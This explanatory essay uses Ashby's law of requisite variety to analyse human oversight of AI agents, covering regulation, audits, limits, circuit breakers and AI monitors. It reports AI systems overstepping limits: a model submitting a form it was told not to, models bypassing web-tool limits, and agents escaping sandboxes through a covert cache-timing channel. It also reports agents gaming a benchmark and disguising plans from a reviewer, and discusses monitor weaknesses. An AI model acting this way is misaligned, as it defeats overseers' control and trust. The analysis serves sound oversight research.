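Many of these duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), dated 12 August, still describes Article 14 as enforceable from August 2026. Janssen had warned readers in July to check the dates before relying on them. The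 Act also leaves out a great deal of AI. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordering salad for supermarkets or writing software.

Public authorities are further removed from each decision than the recruiter and have even less time for it. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, with shorter limits for deaths and the most widespread harm. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A recruitment system handling 5,000 applications a day would process another 110,000 in those 22 days.

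Staffing widens the gap. A hypothetical national authority with 60 inspectors, working in pairs for 45 weeks a year and spending three weeks on each audit, would complete 450 audits a year. If companies run 3,000 high-risk systems, the authority would audit each one about once every 6.7 years, and a company may replace its model several times between audits.

### Can one audit be enough?

Janssen uses the law of requisite variety to argue against relying on one-time audits alone. Such an audit happens once, while a group of AI agents keeps choosing new paths to its goals. Janssen therefore describes an audit that is the only form of oversight as "in the wrong class" for the job, but adds that this is an application of the law and not an information-theoretic proof.

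The caveat is right, because a proof would need a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and nobody has one for a working group of agents. A single inspection can also do lasting good. If an inspector makes a factory fit a stronger safety valve, the valve limits the effect of every later pressure surge, even if she never comes back. Janssen's argument therefore applies to audits that check behaviour without changing the system.

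Suppose auditors examine 10,000 randomly chosen decisions by Anthropic's 30,000 agents and find no serious error. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 10,000. The agents make 43.2 million decisions a day, so there could still be nearly 13,000 serious errors daily. The result also holds only while the agents' later decisions resemble those in the sample. New tasks, tools or models can change those decisions without anyone telling the auditors.

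Even continuous records, an obvious remedy, can leave out what an overseer needs. Janssen gives the example of an organisation with two AI agents, one permitted to read confidential documents about a deal and the other permitted to send messages to the trading desk. Both act within their permissions, and a breach has occurred only if information from the documents ended up in a message. An overseer with a complete, tamper-proof list of both agents' actions can't tell whether this happened, because the list doesn't show where the contents of the message came from.

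So Janssen argues that a record must show which legal category each item belongs to and how the events are related. Otherwise, recording more events will help less and less. Janssen plans to test the claim by giving three panels of experts the same cases but different kinds of record, but hasn't reported any results. The logic of the two-agent example is sound without them, but it is less certain how often breaches take this form. Even a well-designed record would miss information that a person read on one screen and typed into another.

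### Which choices need an overseer

Telukunta and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion than Janssen. They claim the law of requisite variety shows that unaided human oversight of AI agents "fails structurally". They want companies to certify that the overseers' variety, multiplied by a factor for their tools, at least equals the agents' peak variety.

Ashby's law requires overseers to match only the variety that threatens essential variables. They need less variety when several situations call for the same response or when they can tolerate a range of outcomes. If an agent could write a program in a thousand ways and all of them would do the job, that choice creates no work for its overseer. A certificate of the kind Telukunta and colleagues propose would also depend on how someone chose to count the agents' behaviour, just as the variety of a million citizens could be 2 million bits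 or one bit, depending on how it is counted.

Many machines already run without anyone overseeing their individual actions. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of the pump that injects fuel into a car's engine. It works too fast for a person to follow, so engineers define its limits beforehand and build them in. Manheim and Homewood also think some uses of AI, such as a text adventure game, may need no supervision at all, though they warn that developers can easily use this as an excuse to skip supervision.

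They separate control from oversight to work out which cases need which. Control prevents failures before or during operation, either through limits set in advance or through a person who steps in at the time. It is close to what Ashby called regulation, which differs from his controller's job of setting the target. Oversight consists of governance, review after the fact, or both. It can detect a failure, repair the damage or give people a reason to be more careful next time, but it can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control.

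The distinction explains why an organisation can have a lot of oversight and very little control. OpenAI's investigation of the July attack was oversight, and may have been good oversight, but it came after the attack had ended. Slow oversight is often good enough for bank fraud, because a bank that detects a fraudulent payment a day late can sometimes still reverse it. It wouldn't be good enough for an agent that had published patients' medical records, because nobody can undo the disclosure once people have read them.

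Manheim and Homewood judge human control mainly by speed. Control fails when harm arrives before the person can understand the situation and react. They doubt that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is meaningful, since even the developers often don't know what a change will do. They are also wary of adding a person to approve decisions the machine has already made, because the approval is only a formality if the designers never intended that person to use independent judgement.

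They suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure of how well supervision works. The result depends heavily on what counts as coverage, as the company that He and colleagues studied shows. Suppose its reviewers notice half the faults in the changes they review, and authors correct nine-tenths of those. If coverage is the share of changes with human review, which fell from 89 to 68 per cent, the company would correct 40 per cent of all faults this way at first and 31 per cent later. But if people who approve without comment notice nothing, coverage is only the share of changes with a written comment, and the company would correct 18 per cent of faults at first and 9 per cent later.

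It is therefore correct in principle that only essential variables matter, but overseers must then identify the dangerous choices before the harm is done. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A delivery company that loses one truck can send another, but if an earthquake stops most of its trucks at once, it loses control of deliveries as well. Small failures that would be harmless alone can also do serious damage together, as the two agents in Janssen's example could.

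Suppose that on an ordinary night the supermarket chain's AI system finishes its 400,000 orders at two in the morning and the lorries leave at five. A team of five people who take a minute over each order can check 900 of them, or one in 444. They would do well to check only the largest orders, the newest products and any supplier with a recent safety problem. But if the system has a fault that wastes an average of 5p on every order, no single order will look wrong, and the chain will lose £20,000 a night, or £7.3 million a year. The team could check 900 orders every night and never find the fault, while an accountant might find it in an afternoon by comparing the month's total waste with that of the same month last year.

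## Can limits on AI systems reduce what overseers must handle?

A team of five that can check 900 of 400,000 orders is a small regulator facing a large system. Ashby devoted a chapter to this problem, with examples such as an economist trying to prevent a slump and a psychotherapist treating a brain as complicated as his own. Regulators with a fixed channel capacity can't regulate more by reorganising their work. They can only choose where to use that capacity, so the therapist may treat some symptoms and neglect others. Ashby adds that the difficulty comes from the variety of disturbances rather than the size of the system. An enormous system would be easy to regulate if only two kinds of event ever disturbed it.

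Sometimes regulation is impossible and the organism dies, which Ashby calls "an extremely common outcome". In other cases, the organism may be able to lower its standards. In the number game with 64 disturbances, a player who accepts the right 16 results, instead of only eight, needs four responses instead of eight. Ashby thought this solution somewhat trivial. Lowering standards matters more in organisations, because it can happen without anyone deciding to do it. That may have happened at the software company whose reviewers approved twice as many changes without comment.

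People may also be able to hire or build more capacity for the regulator. When they can't, Ashby writes, the only option is to find a constraint, a regularity that makes the real variety of disturbances smaller than it first appears. For example, five freezers that may each work or fail seem to present 2⁵ = 32 patterns, but there are only two if all five run off one cable and only the cable ever fails.

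### Repetition and separable parts

Ashby looks most closely at repetition. Suppose that at any moment a draught, sunshine or a cold flask may disturb the water bath. Over 400 such occasions there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, and no designer could prepare a separate plan for each. But the response that worked for the last draught will work for the next one, so the bath needs only three responses.

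When disturbances repeat, the regulator doesn't have to learn a new response each time, but it must still identify which disturbance has arrived on each of the 400 occasions. An overseer who knows that the supermarket's AI system mistakes funerals for trends can write one rule about flowers for all 400 shops, but a person or a program must apply it every night. The rule is useful only while the old mistakes recur, and a new model may make different ones. A few disturbances are too rare for anyone to learn from. Ashby's example is an observatory that wants its plates and filters ready for a supernova, although its director is unlikely to see two.

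Overseers also have less to handle if they can deal with a system's parts separately. Ashby imagines a machine with 50 inputs, each of which can take 25 values, and someone searching for the one right combination. There are 25⁵⁰ combinations, a number with 70 digits. But if each input affects only its own part of the machine, and the searcher can see when that part is working, she can set the inputs one at a time in at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials. Ashby thought separable parts were so common that people take them for granted. Without them, turning a page of his book might change the lights, start the table moving and alter the speed of the clock.

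The supermarket chain is mostly separable, since having too many lilies in Leeds doesn't affect the cheese in Cardiff. But the shops share lorries, so on a busy night an extra crate for one shop means one fewer for another.

An overseer who finds such regularities has discovered a constraint. She can also impose one, for example by preventing the system from ordering more than 50 crates of anything. Discovering a constraint does not restrict the system, but the regularity may end without warning, as it would if the chain sold half its lorries and every shop began to compete for space. An imposed constraint lasts as long as somebody enforces it, but it also prevents some useful actions. A limit on orders is a form of attenuation, like Beer's weekly summaries, but it stops bad orders from being placed, while the summaries only keep the manager from hearing about them.

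### What each limit removes

The simplest limit is to restrict what the AI system is allowed to do. The chain might let it order only from approved suppliers, and never more than twice a shop's usual amount. Overseers then don't have to deal with orders from an unknown cheesemaker or for a lorry-load of lilies. But the same limits can stop the system from finding a new supplier when an approved one goes bankrupt, or from ordering enough water when a shop really does need three times its usual amount.

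Telling an AI system not to do something is a weaker limit than making it unable to do it. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes Anthropic's October 2026 review of its own tests. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted an online form despite being told to stop before that step. In other tests, models had used link-shortening services to get around the limits on their web tools.

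A standard format for actions instead limits how an agent can express a request. An agent that writes orders in free text can express one request in thousands of ways, and a checker has to interpret them all. A form with fields for the product, the shop, the quantity and one of eight reasons removes that variety. A simple program can then pick out every order over 50 crates, or every order with "local event" as the reason. But the agent can no longer propose anything the form's designer didn't think of, such as splitting a crate between two neighbouring shops.

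Cutting the connections between AI systems lets an overseer consider each one more separately. Suppose a company has ten AI systems, each of which can be in any of ten conditions. If every system can affect every other, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations that might matter. If no system can affect another, the overseer has 100 conditions to understand, ten for each system. But systems that share nothing can't coordinate. If the ordering system gets no information from the system that plans the lorries, it may send out ice cream on a night when the only free lorry has no refrigeration.

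Making actions reversible gives the overseer one response, undoing the action, that works for many mistakes, though it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. If a company keeps deleted customer records for 30 days, its staff can recover from a wrong deletion without knowing why an agent made it, as long as they notice in time. The company pays for the storage, and customers who wanted their records deleted have to wait a month. Some actions, such as defrosting a ton of fish, can't be made reversible.

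A delay before a consequential step gives people time to use responses they already have. If the chain's system finished its orders three hours earlier, at 11 p.m., the team of five could check 1,800 of them instead of 900. But the team would have to work twice as long, and the system would have to forecast without the evening's last sales. A delay also doesn't help if steps keep arriving faster than people can review them. If agents propose 1,000 consequential steps an hour and reviewers can judge 100, the queue grows by 900 every hour, however long each step waits, until somebody starts approving steps unread.

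Limiting how fast AI systems are deployed reduces the number of new problems that arrive together. Suppose the chain buys a new ordering system and tries it in four shops for two weeks. If the system has the fault that wastes 5p on every order, or £50 per shop per night, the chain loses £2,800 during the trial. It would have lost £280,000 over the same two weeks if it had launched the system in all 400 shops. The trial also makes the fault easier to find, because the chain can compare the four shops with the rest.

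But if the new system is sound and saves £100 per shop per night, the other 396 shops miss out on £554,400 in savings while they wait. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of the fault is above two in three. A chain worried only about this fault should launch everywhere at once. The case for going slowly depends on more serious faults, such as one that leads the system to buy cheese that makes people ill.

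### When stock exchanges stop trading

Stock exchanges have tested delays more publicly than anyone else. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what became known as the flash crash. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its speed to trading volume, regardless of price. It took about 20 minutes, whereas the firm had once spent more than five hours on a sale of that size. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster still. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts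 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

Researchers still argue about how much of the crash this sale explains. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading restarted, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for a committee to act, but it is long enough for trading firms' programs to cancel orders or place new ones. A single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and the pause didn't cover the shares themselves. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges had a rule for halting the whole market after a fall of 10 per cent, but the market fell slightly less than that.

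The regulators then introduced halts for individual shares. Under the version that began in 2013, a large company's shares could normally trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stayed at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, every exchange stopped trading the share for five minutes. The band was twice as wide near the opening and the close, when prices tend to move more. This rule prevents extreme prices, so nobody has to respond to a sound company's shares trading at a penny. It also delays price changes that reflect real news. If a company loses its only factory and its shares are suddenly worth 40 per cent less, the price has to fall in steps.

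On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the SEC's staff counted 1,278 of these halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally cost about as much as the basket. When a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. That morning, halts and late openings left traders without reliable prices for many of the shares, and anyone who bought a fund risked being unable to sell it. One of the largest funds that track the S&P 500 index fell by about 26 per cent at its worst, while the index fell by about 5 per cent. Some halts also delayed the recovery, because the bands limit rises as well as falls. The halts weren't the only cause, but they cut connections that traders needed to correct wrong prices.

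A separate rule stops the whole American market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It came into effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | Time of the halt (New York) | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| **9 March** | 9:34 | −7.6% |
| **12 March** | 9:35 | −9.5% |
| **16 March** | 9:30 | −12.0% |
| **18 March** | 12:56 | −5.2% |

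On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts may still have worked, since their purpose was to give people time to think, and many companies were worth less than before. The index never reached the next threshold, a fall of 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and investment firms later concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. But some of its members run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without the halts.

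China had a much worse experience with a similar rule in January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent ended it for the day. On 7 January, prices fell 5 per cent soon after the opening, and the fall reached 7 per cent within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four days in use. Investors who expected the market to close probably brought the closure on by hurrying to sell while they could. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to show how a halt rule can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

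A company that suspends its AI agents could run into both problems. Other systems may be waiting for the agents' output, as the traders were waiting for prices. And customers who expect a suspension will rush to submit their jobs before it starts.

### The pauses of 2026

The exchanges' halts gave people minutes to use responses they already had. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for much longer to build safeguards they lacked.

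OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also reduced the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, it kept some for collecting metrics, logging and authentication.

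That wasn't enough, because in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in almost every service OpenAI had kept connected. They could also escape sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and move between systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache, its fast local memory, and timing how long the data took to load. Anyone who counted only the official connections would have greatly underestimated what the agents could do.

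OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had fixed the weaknesses its agents found and improved its ability to monitor systems and shut them down. It now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet, a limit it kept after the pause.

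OpenAI says that live internet access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation, and it has built an offline collection of web pages for its agents to practise on. If so, restricting access sacrifices little, though an agent that will later book flights on live websites may behave differently there in ways that tests on stored pages can't show. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback in October, when it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

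Outsiders can't easily judge how far OpenAI's safeguards caught up in those 11 days. The company found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

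Anthropic's pause began without an emergency. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees following them. The article also reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make them harder to steal, and has dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

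The number is impressive, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain or how serious the repaired ones were. The pause delays the disturbances a new model would bring but doesn't reduce those existing models cause. Smaller-scale research also continues, which will make up for part of the delay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. OpenAI will restore internet access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that it hasn't explained what those safeguards would be. A stock exchange, by contrast, publishes its 7 per cent threshold in advance. The companies avoid the magnet effect by keeping their criteria vague, but outsiders then can't check whether a pause ended because the safeguards were ready or because the company no longer wanted to wait.

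### What the limits cost

Chin and colleagues describe a general trade-off between variety and alignment. They use "alignment" to mean how far the goals of one part of a system support those of another. A delivery company that lets its drivers choose their own routes can cope with more road closures, but the drivers also have more chances to act against the company's interests. Rules that limit those chances usually also reduce the drivers' effective variety.

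Suppose the supermarket chain holds every order for more than twice a shop's usual amount until a person releases it. On an ordinary night, 400 orders exceed this cap and most of them are mistakes, so the team of five can check them all. During a heatwave, 20,000 orders for water, salad and ice cream exceed the cap, and nearly all of them are correct. The team can release only 900 before the lorries leave. The other 19,100 do not go out, and customers find empty shelves.

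The cap works on the ordinary night because most disturbances come from the AI system. In the heatwave the disturbance comes from outside, and the cap stops the system from responding to it. The overseers must then respond themselves, though they needed the cap because they had too little capacity. The chain can reduce this problem by letting a manager lift the cap for a whole class of products with one decision, if she hears about the weather in time.

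Chin and colleagues say that the trade-off is common but not universal, and some limits remove almost nothing useful. The butler would lose nothing if his employer forbade him to serve a whisky that no guest will drink. Similarly, an ordering system loses little if it can't read staff medical records. Overseers should look for such limits first, although it is hard to know beforehand which responses a system will never need.

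Competition makes even a sensible limit hard to keep. If one chain caps its orders and its rival doesn't, customers will go to the rival. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A limit that one company adopts alone may also move the activity elsewhere without reducing it. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its listed shares, but other exchanges kept trading them. The price bands introduced afterward apply to every American exchange.

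Amodei makes the same argument for AI. He wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and to let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous. He has an interest in the outcome, because his company, Anthropic, had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before he published his essay and can afford inspections that a small competitor can't. His interest is a reason to examine the details of his proposed rules, but it doesn't refute his point that voluntary limits put the companies that adopt them at a disadvantage.

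On the same day, OpenAI instead proposed capping how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise as safeguards improved, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. In Ashby's terms, this would let the variety of AI systems grow only as fast as the capacity to regulate them. That is the right goal, but the cap would have to be expressed as a number. Intelligence is at least as hard to measure as the variety of a million citizens, and companies would have a strong incentive to choose the measure on which their own models score lowest.

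Limits delay benefits as well as harm. If a new model would lead to a treatment that saves 100 lives a week, a six-week delay means that 600 more people die, and nobody will ever know who they were. The case for accepting such a delay is strongest when an AI system can do irreversible damage faster than anyone can respond, and when the people at risk never agreed to the risk. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and those organisations had no say in how OpenAI trained the agents. Bainbridge's rule for chemical plants, that engineers shouldn't build a system if they can't provide a reliable automatic response, is also sensible for AI in the most extreme cases.

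## Can people build regulators that handle more variety than they can?

Bainbridge's rule assumes that engineers can sometimes build a response that is better than their own. They clearly can, since a boiler's safety valve opens before an operator could read the gauge. Ashby found this puzzling because making a regulator is itself an act of regulation, so his law applies to it. The maker has to select an arrangement of parts that works from the many that don't. If sociologists lack the capacity to regulate an economy, one might expect them also to lack the capacity to build something that could.

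Ashby argued that a regulator can select or build another regulator with a larger capacity than its own. He called this amplification of regulation.

### The crane driver and the thermostat

An amplifier rarely enlarges its input. When a crane driver lifts a locomotive by moving a control handle, the force comes from coal or oil, and the driver only directs it. Ashby compares the driver to a boy who seems strong only because his father does the lifting. The crane's designer has to remember that energy is conserved and nothing has really been amplified, but the manager of the quay can ignore this, because without a crane the locomotive may never get onto the ship.

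People can supplement their own ability to regulate by choosing a machine that regulates for them. Ashby imagines a man whose electrical apparatus suffers hundreds of fluctuations a second in the mains voltage, which he couldn't correct by hand. He has a manufacturer's catalogue that lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Choosing one item from three takes 1.6 bits. If he orders the stabiliser, it will correct the voltage for as long as it lasts.

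The next example is the water bath. Suppose its temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, each time either up or down. That is one bit per correction, or 36,500 bits a year, which the owner could probably supply himself but would rather not. Ashby supposes that making a thermostat costs 1,000 bits of selection, spent on choosing the right parts and connecting them properly. Over a year the gain is

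36,500 / 1,000 ≈ 36.

The figure of 1,000 bits is invented, and the gain depends on how long the thermostat stays useful. By the tenth day, after 1,000 corrections, it has saved as many bits as it took to make. Over ten years the gain would be 365. But if the bath changed so often that the owner needed a new thermostat every week, he would use 1,000 bits to save 700, and would do better to work the switch himself.

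Amplification therefore relies on disturbances that repeat, so the gain isn't a fixed property of the machine. The thermostat's gain of 36, for example, doesn't apply to a fire in the laboratory. This dependence on repetition is a problem for the certificate that Telukunta and colleagues propose, because a company may measure the gain from its overseers' tools on familiar failures, and that gain may not hold for new ones.

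In Ashby's largest example, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. Suppose each room needs a correction every five minutes. If the men work the controls themselves, each has 100 rooms and must make 1,200 corrections an hour, or one every three seconds, while running between floors. If each room instead has an air conditioner that breaks down once every 100 days on average, the men work as mechanics and make 20 repairs a day in total, or one each.

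### Where the extra variety comes from

Some of the extra variety comes from the people who designed and manufactured the air conditioners, and the rest comes from the rooms. Each machine senses the temperature and humidity around it, and this information never passes through a mechanic. The building has 2,000 separate channels from room to machine, so the capacity of twenty men no longer limits how much regulation the rooms can have.

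The law still holds at both stages. The air conditioners need enough responses to handle the weather, and the mechanics need enough to handle breakdowns such as worn fans and blocked filters. Ashby held that the law, like the conservation of energy, forbids direct magnification but allows supplementation. The arrangement works because breakdowns are rarer than changes in the weather and come at different times. If all 2,000 machines had the same faulty part and it failed on the same hot afternoon, the twenty men would again be unable to keep up.

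How much selection a person supplies also depends on how much others have already done. In one exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. Specifying the picture as 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, takes about 49,800 bits. If the Queen chooses it from three submitted designs, she supplies 1.6 bits. Directors who choose among three plans drafted by an AI system likewise supply 1.6 bits. They make a real choice, but choosing among the plans cannot remove a flaw that all three share.

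Ashby thought that mammals had been amplifying regulation for a long time. Their genes build a few basic regulators in the embryo's brain, and after birth these develop the rest of the brain in response to what the animal experiences. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genes can't specify each connection separately, so chance and the surroundings supply much of the detail.

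Ashby then asked whether people could go further and build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He was hopeful, though he called these last chapters somewhat speculative. He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from the possible ones, so if selection can be amplified, intelligence can be too. He imagined a "talking Black Box" that kept giving correct answers to difficult problems, and thought we could hardly deny that it behaved intelligently.

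Seventy years later such boxes exist, but Ashby's argument shows only that the law doesn't rule out a regulator for society's ills, not that anyone can build one. He also assumes that somebody has decided what counts as an ill.

### Content moderation

Large online platforms already regulate in two stages. People at a video platform write the rules about what users may post, label examples for the software to learn from, and decide disputed cases. The software examines the videos, and people never review most of its decisions. TikTok reported removing about 211 million videos in the first three months of 2025. Software removed about 184 million of them, or 87 per cent. TikTok later restored about 7.5 million videos, or 3.6 per cent of all those removed.

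The 3.6 per cent covers only the mistakes that somebody found and TikTok admitted, so it is not an error rate. It leaves out every harmful video that stayed up, and some users whose videos TikTok removed by mistake will not have complained.

YouTube showed in 2020 what the human staff had been contributing. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company let its software remove more videos without waiting for a person. These are the rounded figures for the quarters before and after the change:

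| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Videos removed** | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| **Appeals** | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| **Appeals that succeeded** | 25% | 50% |

YouTube had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, so part of the increase came from a stricter policy. Even so, the share of successful appeals probably wouldn't have doubled if the software could draw all the distinctions that people draw. A clip of a bombing may be propaganda or a news report, and a reviewer can often tell which from details that the software misses. YouTube brought reviewers back later that year. Reviewers on such platforms are now left mostly with appeals, borderline cases and kinds of content that are new to the software. Bainbridge described similar leftover work in chemical plants.

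### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

AI companies now regulate their own agents in a similar way. OpenAI uses models to monitor its internal coding agents, its long-running sessions and the training of its most advanced models. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months one monitor checked tens of millions of records of coding agents at work. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by staff testing it, and none at the highest level. Human teams reviewed the alerts.

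A person who spent five minutes on each record would need more than 400 working years to read ten million. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. OpenAI's staff supply the definitions of severity, the tests and the final judgement. The monitor gets the records directly from the agents, as an air conditioner measures the temperature of its room directly.

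OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so a failure that looks harmless to both them and the monitor is neither reported nor flagged. The monitor also checks actions only after the agent has taken them. Until it is fast enough to check them beforehand, it is what Manheim and Homewood call oversight, and an alert can prevent only later failures, if somebody acts on it in time.

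A regulator's channel can also get worse when the system it regulates changes. OpenAI acknowledged that its newest model had become harder to monitor and called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### AI systems that correct other AI systems

Monitoring finds failures but does not correct them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can also correct them. They chose ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as stating something the model has reason to know is false, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and revealing private information. For each, they picked three to five benchmarks (standard scored tests).

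Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, devise a training method and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and code, and used them to plan their next attempts. The researchers threw out any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

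For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditor tried to provoke the behaviour in conversation, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas. The people covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, however. Each person had up to eight hours to write down a method and never saw how it scored, so they couldn't improve it. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. If 150 methods had no effect and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still seem to improve the model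 by about 5 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's score on behavioural audits to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is close to what Ashby had in mind, since a smaller regulator helped to make a larger one. But the audits covered only the ten behaviours people had listed. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, so on these tasks people contributed most by deciding what to measure. The agents would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has a test for.

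The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

The true rate may be higher, because the reviewer that approved each method and the one that confirmed cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8. If the model tends to find a certain trick acceptable, it may overlook that trick when reviewing another copy's work. The researchers also had the operating system keep the unseen benchmark out of the agents' reach, a safeguard that didn't depend on the model's judgement.

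### Why a second copy adds little

Suppose two monitors each miss 5 per cent of an agent's failures. If their errors are independent, both miss the same failure only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. If their errors are identical, both miss it 5 per cent of the time, and the second monitor is useless. In general, if *p* is the share that each monitor misses and *r* is the correlation between their errors, both miss

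p² + r × p(1 − p).

| Correlation between errors | Failures that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.25% |
| **0.25** | 1.4% |
| **0.5** | 2.6% |
| **0.75** | 3.8% |
| **1** | 5% |

The same point can be put in terms of information. If D is the set of disturbances and M₁ and M₂ are the monitors' reports, what the two reveal together is

I(D; M₁, M₂) = I(D; M₁) + I(D; M₂ | M₁).

The last term is the variety that the second monitor adds beyond what the first already reports. It is zero when the second monitor is an exact copy of the first.

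Two runs of one language model are close to exact copies, though chance affects the wording of each answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured small models' errors in making rough numerical estimates. On most of the tasks, the errors of two runs of the same model correlated at about 0.9, and those of two different models at about 0.6.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to compare models that allows for agreement by chance. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent. The simplest measure of similarity is therefore

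(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 91 per cent of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the probability a model assigns to each answer. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

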